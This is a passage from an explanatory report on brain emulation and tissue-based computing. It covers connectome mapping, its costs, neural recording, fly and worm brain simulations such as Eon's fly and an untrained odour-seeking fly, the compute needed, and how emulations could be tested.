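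These researchers have interests of their own, since many use organoids to study disease and depend on donors, funders and regulators who might be alarmed by talk of thinking tissue. Their complaint is still consistent with the experiments, though it concerns present claims and leaves open what tissue might do in the future. The companies themselves often describe less ambitious uses. Spichak reports that outside researchers can rent time on some of these systems through the cloud, and expects the first benefits to be in health research.

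### What no culture has done

No one has yet shown that a culture can keep a skill for long. Kagan and colleagues did not reliably find improvement across several days. They suggest that cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory, and that other cell types or more complex structures might do better. If they are right, a tissue mind would need something like a hippocampus as well as a cortex. Immature synapses or missing chemical signals could also be the cause. Neurons in a living brain can preserve memories for decades, so the limit probably comes from the cultures rather than the neurons themselves.

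DishBrain's cells also did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the culture warmed up and liquid evaporated, which changed the balance of salts. Better life support may solve this. But a culture that could be trained for only an hour at a time and forgot everything between sessions could never accumulate knowledge, however quickly it learned within each session.

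None of these experiments has shown transfer either, in which learning one task makes another easier, as knowing tennis helps a person learn squash. To test for it, researchers would need a culture that still retained what it had learned from the first task when it started the second. They would also need the same electrodes and feedback for both tasks, so that any advantage came from changes in the tissue and not from better software.

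Language is much further away. Brainoware's speech recognition and Bristol's Braille reader sort signals into categories that people chose beforehand, and software assigns the labels. Neither system connects a word to an object, follows the order of words in a sentence or answers a question. A culture could in principle learn to do these things, since a child's brain does, but it would need to retain what it learns and build on it, as a child does. A convincing first step would be for a culture to keep a skill for a week with all its software frozen, then learn a related task faster than an untrained culture of the same age.

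## Mapping a brain and recording its activity

Emulation would avoid the problem of teaching a culture, but it requires a map of a brain's neurons and synapses, as well as recordings of living neurons. Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a fruit fly, and better software is making a mouse brain a realistic target. Recording is much further behind, and in humans it may never cover more than a tiny part of the brain.

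### From fixed tissue to a wiring map

Nearly all existing maps that show synapses come from electron microscopy. After preserving the brain, technicians stain its membranes with heavy metals and embed it in resin to make it firm enough to cut. For the largest mouse map so far, a team cut about one cubic millimetre of cortex into 25,000 slices, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. Each slice was therefore about 40 nanometres thick. A microscope photographs every slice in small tiles, which software aligns and stacks into a three-dimensional image.

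Other software traces the neurons through the stack. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe their Google team's flood-filling network, which starts at a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. Tracing software can break one neuron into fragments (a split error) or join parts of different neurons (a merge error).

Even a very low error rate can break the map of an axon into pieces, because axons are long and the slices are thin. An axon that ran straight for one centimetre would cross 250,000 slices of 40 nanometres. If the software lost track of it only once in every 100,000 slices, the axon would still end up in three or four pieces. Only one piece would connect to the cell body, so the map would not show which neuron the synapses on the other pieces belonged to.

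People therefore have to proofread the result, but they can't do all the tracing themselves. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) built a tool that let trained annotators follow axons at about 1.5 millimetres an hour and dendrites at about 2.1, 4 to 13 times faster than earlier methods. Superinteressante reports that the neurons' branches in the mouse sample total about four kilometres. Tracing them all at those speeds would take one person 950 to 1,300 years of full-time work.

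### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

An electron microscope shows the membranes of every cell in a slice, along with its synapses, but reveals very little about molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues list neurotransmitters, receptor types and ion channels among what these images mostly leave out. A modeller can count the synapses between two neurons without knowing how strong they are. Gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells, are also easy to miss.

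Expansion microscopy could supply much of this information. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue evenly in all directions. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres. If the tissue becomes E times as wide, the finest detail that the microscope can resolve in the original brain is ideally

d = 250/E nanometres.

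Expanding tissue twentyfold would give a resolution of 12.5 nanometres by this formula. Zanichelli and colleagues report an actual resolution of about 25 nanometres in worms and about 20 in mouse cortex, which is fine enough to trace densely packed neurons. Light microscopes can detect coloured labels attached to particular proteins, so the same images can show both wiring and molecules, though they show only the proteins that researchers chose to label.

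The tissue's volume also grows with the cube of the linear expansion factor, E, so a twentyfold expansion would turn a mouse brain into about 3 litres of gel and a human brain into nearly 10 cubic metres. Technicians would have to cut a human brain into pieces before expanding it. Light microscopes have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet imaged one that quickly in enough detail to trace every axon.

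Protein barcodes could reduce proofreading. Researchers genetically alter neurons so that each makes its own random combination of proteins. If two distant fragments contain the same combination, software can infer that they belong to the same neuron, even if the stretch between them is missing. Bitbow, a system for flies, can place each of five fluorescent proteins in any or all of three parts of the cell. Each of the resulting 15 labels is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 combinations, excluding the one with no labels.

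A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so some would share a barcode. Giving every neuron a unique barcode would take at least 27 labels in a mouse and 37 in a human, and more in practice, because random combinations sometimes coincide. But the barcodes may not all have to be unique, since the software mainly has to distinguish neurons whose branches pass close together.

In humans, the greater difficulty is that neurons must make these proteins while alive, so someone who wanted a barcoded brain would need gene therapy throughout it before death. Barcodes may therefore help much more with the first mouse map than with the first human one. Electron microscopy needs no such preparation, and technicians can add many molecular labels after death.

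X-ray microscopes, a third option, can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so they require less cutting. Some have resolved details under 40 nanometres in specialised laboratories, but they are less mature than the other methods.

### The largest maps so far

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole body | 302 | About 5,000, plus 600 gap junctions | First map in 1986, about ten more since |
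| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | 50 to 54.5 million | Published in 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million | Announced in 2025, published in 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 100,000 | No final count | Imaged and traced, with proofreading under way |
| Mouse, 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million | Published in 2025, mostly not proofread |
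| Human, 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | No proofread count | Published in 2024, with 104 neurons proofread |

The first worm map took 15 years. The team traced neurons with coloured pens on printed images and combined sections from several animals, because no single worm gave a complete set. Later maps show that up to 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the neurons that touch one another are mostly the same. A map of one animal is therefore only a rough guide to another, even in a species known for its uniformity.

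The map of the female fly brain was the first complete brain map of an adult animal that can walk and see, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain*. That article gives 50 million connections, while Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* gives the higher figure in the table. The male map followed a year later in HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) and appeared in the journal Cell in September 2026. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the muscles. Januszewski and Jain call the male map the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

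*Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, in The New Indian Express, gives more than twice as many connections for the male fly as Google does. This may be because a single sending site in a fly's brain often faces several receiving sites, so the total depends on whether researchers count sending or receiving sites.

Another team released a complete map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord earlier in 2026. A year before, Zanichelli and colleagues had expected this to take several more years, so fly mapping has moved faster than specialists predicted.

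The zebrafish map has taken longer. A team imaged a whole larval brain at synaptic resolution in 2022, but in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described the fully proofread map as upcoming. They also announced a forthcoming paper with Harvard that would combine structure and molecular types across an entire larval brain, for the first time in a vertebrate. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* names the adult *Danionella*, another small fish, as a target.

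Mapping a mammal's brain is a much bigger step. The mouse sample took more than 150 neuroscientists seven years and covers about 0.2% of the brain. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The human sample is the same size as the mouse one but is less than a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully proofread fewer than 1% of its neurons.

### Automating the corrections

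Proofreading fly neurons has become much quicker. In an early trial reconstruction in 2018, researchers spent an average of 11.2 hours on each neuron. By the time the complete female brain was reconstructed, better software had cut this to about 19 minutes, and proofreading the whole brain took 33 person-years.

*Autoproof* (2025) went further on the male map, with a program that uses the fragments' shapes, their synapses and the original image to predict which ones belong together. It would let people make 90% of the useful joins with 20% of the effort. The program also automatically attached 200,000 of a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. Those additions raised the share of connections on the map by only 1.3 percentage points, presumably because most loose fragments are small. The last few per cent of a map may therefore take a lot of work to add, and nobody knows how much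 of what is still missing an emulation could do without.

For mammals, the most important advance is probably PATHFINDER, a system that proposes ways to join fragments and then checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier methods. They calculate that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previous estimates assumed.

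More data should improve such systems. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, released more than 716,000 proofreading decisions that experts had made on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, so that others can train software on them. They still describe proofreading as the slowest step in mapping synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic and estimate that recent tools have cut its cost to about that of imaging. Both could be right, because proofreading can be affordable for one cubic millimetre and still delay a project hundreds of times as large.

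### What a mouse or human map would cost

Mapping the original worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the current cost at about $100 per neuron for brains with fewer than a million neurons and over $1,000 per neuron for mice. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would cost more than $70 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost at least $86 trillion.

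*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse brain map and $100 billion for a human one. These are sums that a government or a group of funders might spend, not estimates of today's costs. The cost of mapping would have to fall to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.20 for the human to stay within these budgets.

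The summary extends the past trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would meet both thresholds. That looks optimistic, because it would take a further hundredfold fall in about five years. From the worm to the zebrafish, the cost per neuron fell about 165-fold in nearly 40 years, or tenfold every 18 years. The trend is also based on small animals, whose neurons take up little space. A mouse brain has about 20 times as much volume per neuron as a fly brain, and a human brain has more than twice as much as a mouse brain, so there is more tissue to image and trace for each cell.

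Proofreading used to make even the mouse threshold look out of reach. In an estimate for a whole mouse brain that the research charity Wellcome published in 2023, proofreading cost far more than imaging. PATHFINDER's reported rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour would change this. Zanichelli and colleagues put a fly's brain at 0.04 cubic millimetres, and their summary makes a mouse's 10,000 times as large, or 400 cubic millimetres. (The data sizes that Boergens and colleagues give imply about 370.) Since 400 cubic millimetres is 4 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, the proofreading would take

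4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 6 million hours.

The table shows what this would mean, assuming workers earn $25 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. The earlier rate is 84 times slower. The human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

| | Hours | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, earlier rate | 500 million | 250,000 | $12.5 billion |
| Mouse, with PATHFINDER | 6 million | 3,000 | $150 million |
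| Human, with PATHFINDER | 18 billion | 9 million | $450 billion |

With PATHFINDER, proofreading would use about 15% of a $1 billion mouse budget. For a human brain, it would still cost more than four times the whole $100 billion budget, before imaging. Another tenfold improvement would reduce the cost to $45 billion, but the work would still take 45,000 people 20 years. The calculation assumes the best reported speed throughout, and the software may do worse in other parts of the brain or in human tissue.

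In 2017 Matveev and Meirovitch expected a microscope with 61 electron beams to take about six months to image a cubic millimetre of tissue. At that speed, imaging a mouse brain in ten years would require 20 microscopes, and imaging a human brain in the same time would require 60,000. Newer microscopes are faster, and fixed tissue doesn't have to be imaged all at once, so the main obstacle is money.

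The images would take up about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) for a human. New compression methods can shrink such data up to 128 times. That much compression would reduce a human scan to 16 to 22 exabytes, provided it didn't remove details that modellers needed later.

### What a map leaves out

A complete wiring map still doesn't show how a brain behaves. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different paths from those the wiring predicted, mainly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses, which can affect cells they aren't connected to. Since the worm has the best-studied wiring of any animal, this is strong evidence that modellers need more than a connectome.

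Recordings can supply some of the values a model needs for each cell, but recordings alone are often not enough, because different sets of values can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can tell which by switching one neuron on or off, as the worm team did.

A map can make such experiments more practical. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, which form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, which leaves about 2 million. One proposal for measuring how fly neurons influence each other relies on this reduction, assuming that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other. The worm results suggest that this approach could miss important signals, at least in animals that rely heavily on chemical signals outside synapses.

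Ideally, the map and the recordings would come from the same animal, because wiring varies between individuals. In the mouse project, researchers recorded activity in the cubic millimetre of cortex while the animal watched videos, before slicing the tissue. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset that combines a map and recordings from the same animal for an entire larval zebrafish brain. This dataset is probably the best material so far for learning how a vertebrate's wiring produces its activity.

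### How much of a brain researchers can record

No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell individual cells apart. Schons estimates that the largest share recorded so far is about 80% in larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in the mouse, 1% in the fruit fly and almost none in humans.

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. The method covers many neurons but is slow. In one zebrafish dataset, a microscope followed more than 70,000 neurons for two hours but measured each one only about once a second, and a neuron can fire dozens of times a second. Electrodes can time each firing to the millisecond, but they record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons.

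Zanichelli and colleagues compare recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of times each is measured per second, capped at 200. Recording all 100,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish at that rate would give 20 million measurements per second. The calcium recording covers most of the brain but gives about 70,000 measurements per second, or 0.35% of that total.

Voltage imaging, in which a protein responds directly to a cell's electrical state, could close much of this gap. One team recorded 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, which comes to a quarter to a third of the full rate. So far, the team has presented data from only one fish, and recordings with this method are short.

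Worms are hard to record because they wriggle, and flies are hard to record because their neurons are tiny and their brains are full of air tubes that scatter light. In 2025, a team surgically removed some of these tubes and imaged a whole fly brain 28 times a second. Each point in the image was about 10 micrometres deep, but most cell bodies in the central brain are only 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the recording did not separate individual neurons.

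In mice, researchers have recorded the activity of about a million neurons, all in the cortex. Light scatters in tissue, which limits how deep optical methods can record, and deeper electrodes damage the brain. Schons thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if at all. Few people would accept the genetic changes and surgery that the best animal methods require.

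Modellers will therefore need rules for inferring a human brain's activity from its structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning these rules in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying them to mammals. This seems the most sensible plan available, but rules that work in fish may fail for cells found only in mammals. Researchers could test the rules on the partial recordings from mice by setting aside some of the recorded cells, predicting their activity, and comparing the predictions with the recordings.

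Funders could pay for the first part of this plan without committing to emulate a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* argues that a shortage of good experimental data limits the field more than computers or algorithms do. It estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a project could measure how much each additional hour of recording or kind of molecular label improves a model. Nobody can properly estimate the cost of a human emulation without those measurements.

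## Turning a brain map into a working simulation

To turn a wiring map into a simulation, modellers have to describe the neurons with equations, which contain many numbers that no map supplies. Scientists have known the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986, yet no model behaves like a whole worm. Fruit fly models have done better. One predicts which neurons make a fly feed, and in October 2026 a team reported a simulated fly that finds the source of an odour without any training.

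### The numbers a map leaves out

Most large models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. Suppose time moves in small steps of length Δ, and Vᵢ(t) is the voltage of neuron i. Then, in a simple version,

Vᵢ(t+Δ) = Vᵢ(t) + (Δ/τ)(V_rest − Vᵢ(t)) + Σⱼ w Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − d).

The middle term pulls the voltage back toward its resting level, V_rest, faster if the time constant τ is short. The last term adds the input from other neurons. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. The value of sⱼ is 1 if neuron j fired a short delay d ago, and 0 otherwise. Each synapse changes the voltage by w. When the voltage reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

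A brain map shows only how neurons are connected. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it leaves out the synapses' strengths and delays and the cells' electrical properties. Even whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory has to be inferred, using software that predicts from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

Small errors in the other numbers can change whether a simulated neuron fires. If the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest and each synapse adds 0.5 millivolts, 20 synapses active at once will make the neuron fire. If the true value is 0.4 millivolts per synapse, the same 20 synapses add only 8 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

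Researchers can measure such values by patch clamping, in which they place an electrode on a single living cell. This method is very accurate, but it works on only about three neurons at once. They can also infer values from a cell's type and molecules, or fit them by adjusting the model until it reproduces recorded activity. Where they have no data, they use a value from earlier research for every cell.

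Simulating real neurons takes more than this equation. Detailed models divide each cell into compartments and track each compartment's ion channels, which come in dozens of kinds. Gap junctions need a separate term because they pass current even when no neuron fires. Neuromodulators would make w and θ vary with hunger, sleep or fear. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows how much an emulation would lose by leaving out glia, the brain's supporting cells. Simulating learning also requires rules for changing w over time.

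### Forty years with the worm's wiring

With only 302 neurons, the worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. In the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who is trying to do it describes more than 25 years of failed attempts. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control the worm's movement, and the simulated worm responded to virtual pokes on the head. But the team didn't know the cells' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. Many other values might have worked equally well, so the ones it found weren't necessarily those of the real worm.

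OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build a complete and realistic simulation of a worm. That year David Dalrymple, who was running a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012. OpenWorm has made little progress in ten years because it lacks data, according to the Asterisk article.

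According to the article, these projects struggled because they started when patch clamping was the only way to learn how a neuron behaves electrically. Brighter proteins for calcium imaging and fast microscopes that light up a thin sheet of tissue became available only later. The author now proposes to film the brains of thousands of worms during many kinds of behaviour. Symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for formulas to fit data, would then estimate the electrical properties of every neuron and the strength of every connection.

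This plan is sensible, but recordings alone often can't show which neuron drives which. Dalrymple had intended to find out by using light to disturb living worms' neurons thousands of times. Combining the two approaches seems more promising than either alone, though the equations would still need to cover the chemical signals that bypass the worm's synapses.

A shortage of people may also explain the slow progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Current worm models, which combine neurons with a body and its surroundings, reproduce basic behaviours. They do not yet meet the Asterisk author's higher standard, which requires a simulated worm on a simulated plate to respond to pokes and light as a real one does, without drifting further from reality over time.

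### Predicting when a fly will feed

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons of the fly brain as leaky integrate-and-fire cells. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and delay, all taken from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter is synaptic strength, and the model uses a single value of it for all 50 million synapses.

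The team switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

The team then tested the model against living flies by stimulating 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the model and then with light in real flies. The model predicted that stimulating 11 of the types would make a fly lift its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95 types, 4 also made the fly lift its tube, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

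That figure makes the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types affect the feeding tube and a model that always answered "no" would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* exaggerates the result by saying the model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, since the test covered only one movement.

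Some of the errors have likely explanations. Neurons in the model fire only when something excites them, whereas many neurons in a living fly fire all the time. Shiu and colleagues suspect that one cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding by silencing a neuron that normally inhibits the circuit, which has no effect in the model because that neuron is already silent. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, which probably explains why another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself were silent.

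### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X a few days later that the company had uploaded a fly.

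Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events such as touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates Shiu's brain model. It then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes the result to a separate program that moves the legs. That program had already learned to imitate walking flies.

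A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used a handful, and its engineers manually set how strongly each affected the body. The simulated eyes were partly "decorative", since visual input had little influence on behaviour. Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but it means the brain model was selecting among movements that another program could already produce.

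Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington answered with *The digital sphinx*, which linked a model of a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the links until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that any random network connected to the body using Eon's method might produce a walking fly.

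The sphinx isn't an exact test of Eon's method, because Eon says it chose its links by hand, while Brunton trained hers. One reviewer also pointed out that a worm's circuits produce rhythms, which could help with walking. The reviewers wanted the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random one to test whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Even without that test, the sphinx is good evidence that a simulation can produce lifelike walking without a realistic brain.

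Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation.

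More demonstrations appeared online that summer, after Janelia released the male fly's connectome. They appeared to show fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, fighting in Doom and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations had no working path from the senses through the brain to movement. The author of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. Training is a legitimate way to build a controller, and *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a trained controller based on the fly's connectome. But training makes it hard to tell what the original wiring contributed.

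### A fly that nobody trained

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Eon's critics wanted. The simulation used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the parameters that Shiu and colleagues had published. Fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. Odours and approaching objects set the activity of sensory neurons, and activity in the leg motor neurons moved the legs.

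Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, then searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls. For comparison, the team shuffled the wiring, giving every neuron new partners but keeping the number and signs of its connections.

| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring | 18% |
| Measured wiring, mushroom body disabled | 11% |
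| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from earlier runs, senses off | 2% |

These results are the best evidence so far that a connectome can guide a body without training. The gap between the top two rows shows that the particular wiring matters, and the last row shows that the fly was responding to what it sensed. The result for the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that handles odour memories, is less surprising because the team's own rules used its output to steer.

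The model also made many errors. Before putting the network in a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using pass criteria set in advance, and seven passed. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fired correctly, but the signal didn't reach the jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, much of that signal travels through gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the map lacks. When the team added one by hand, the signal got through. Steering was also partly backwards. Stronger activity in the legs on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas activating the same steering neuron turns a real fly towards it.

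The unadjusted model also activated too many of the cells that store odour memories. In real flies, a pair of large neurons inhibits these cells, so that only 5 to 10% of them respond to any one odour. In the model, an odour activated 68% of them, and most kept firing after the odour stopped. Most of this excess activity came from a group of excitatory neurons, whose output the team had to cut to 15% of its original strength to get realistic responses. A little of it came from the inhibitory pair, which software had wrongly labelled as excitatory.

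### Why neuron counts mislead

Matching a brain's neuron count isn't enough to reproduce its behaviour. Minnick's shuffled fly had as many neurons as the intact one but reached about a fifth as many odour sources. Likewise, the 2024 human-scale simulation had 86 billion simplified neurons but couldn't reproduce a human brain's behaviour because it had no map of human wiring to follow.

Models of mammalian brains that aim for realism are much smaller. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that researchers had modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the 70 million in a mouse's brain. Modellers of mammalian cortex also have to use algorithms to estimate much of the wiring. The European Union's Human Brain Project set out in 2013, with about a billion euros, to simulate a human brain, but it missed its goals.

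### Computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail. The estimate is roughly the number of parts, times the operations per part at each step, times the steps per second. At the electrophysiology level, for example, 10¹⁵ compartments each need about 1,000 operations per step, and there are 10,000 steps a second, which gives 10²² operations a second.

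| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 values each | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 chemicals each | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes | 10¹⁶ compartments, 1,000 proteins in 10 states | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
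| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |

AI Impacts (2015) notes that the Oxford workshop's participants considered 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible requirements.

The Frontier supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. El Capitan overtook it in 2024 but is less than twice as fast. AI data centres can do more if low precision is good enough. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach a total of 10²⁰. That is ample for simulating a spiking network, but only a hundredth of what simulating electrophysiology requires and a hundred-thousandth of what simulating the metabolome requires.

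The roadmap also estimated when a billion dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second. Its trend for supercomputers implied 2008, and its slower trend for ordinary computers implied 2023. The slower trend turned out to be about right. If computers keep improving at that pace, there would be enough computing power to simulate a brain at the electrophysiology level by around 2049 and at the metabolome level by around 2068.

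More recent estimates for simple neurons are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would therefore need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. One of today's best AI chips can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take four to seven such chips for a mouse and 4,500 to 9,000 for a human. Large data centres have far more chips than that. The harder part is passing signals between chips quickly enough, since a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands on others.

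Computing power probably won't delay emulation if simple neuron models are good enough. If a faithful model needs every compartment of every cell, hardware could delay a human emulation by decades after the map is ready, unless modellers find shortcuts or accept an emulation that runs very slowly.

### How to test an emulation

Researchers can check parts of the method before they have a whole animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest generating an artificial network, slicing it virtually and seeing whether the tracing software recovers the original wiring. They also propose modelling one circuit at the finest possible resolution, then simplifying the model until its behaviour changes. This would show other modellers which details they can omit.

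Testing whole-brain models on recordings that weren't used to fit them will catch many bad ones, but not all, because a flexible program can learn to predict brain activity without reproducing its causes. A harder test is to silence the same neuron in the animal and the model. If the two respond alike to many new disturbances like this, the match is hard to explain unless the model shares the brain's causes. Researchers should also run the same tests on a shuffled network, as Minnick and colleagues did.

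Under the softer definition of emulation, a model could reasonably pass if it differed from the animal no more than the animal varies between repeats of the same experiment. No such standard exists yet. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of agreed tests among the field's main problems. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

Testing a human emulation would be harder, because recordings cover so little of any human brain. Researchers would have to rely on what the emulation did and said, and on evidence that the same method had worked in animals. They could ask it about events only the original person would remember, which would test its memory well but little else.

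### Forming new memories

Most of the models described here have fixed synapses, so they can't learn. A human emulation with fixed synapses might remember the person's life up to the scan, but it could hold a new fact only while the right neurons kept firing. It would soon forget a new colleague. Written notes would help, but they couldn't replace practice at a new job. Such a system could be useful and might manage a short conversation, but it wouldn't meet this report's bar for arrival, which includes learning over years.

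To learn, a model needs a rule that changes its synapses. In a fly, dopamine weakens the output synapses of cells that have just responded to an odour. A simple version of the rule is

w_new = w_old(1 − αKD),

where K is the cell's recent activity, D is the amount of dopamine and α sets the speed of learning. If either K or D is zero, the synapse stays as it was, so the fly learns only about odours that coincide with the dopamine signal.

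Minnick and colleagues added dopamine-driven weakening of connections to their simulated fly, and it began to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. In the unadjusted network, training on one odour weakened the response to every odour by about the same amount, because nearly the same cells responded to all of them. After the team reduced the overactive connections, the learning became more specific. With the strongest training, the response to an odour that shared no receptor types with the trained odour changed about a quarter as much as the response to the trained odour, while the response to one that shared most of them changed almost as much. Real flies generalise between odours in a similar way.

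This result is encouraging, but it involves one rule at one set of synapses in an animal whose learning circuit biologists understand unusually well. A human emulation would need rules for many kinds of synapse, including rules for growing new connections and removing old ones, which Zanichelli and colleagues place at the top of their scale. Such rules are difficult to discover from a dead brain, because a scan records each synapse's state at one moment, not how it would change. Recordings from living animals are also short, with even the longest covering less than a hundredth of an animal's life.

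Errors in these rules would also build up, because a learning model keeps changing its synapses, unlike a fixed one. It could lose old memories or become unstable after months of apparently normal behaviour.

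## What forecasters expect from each route and from conventional AI

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the 2040s to 2125. Almost nobody has predicted a date for a human-level mind made of cultured tissue. Even if forecasters agreed on a date for each route, those dates alone wouldn't show which is more likely to come first. Most people who have considered the question expect conventional AI to arrive before either.

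### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

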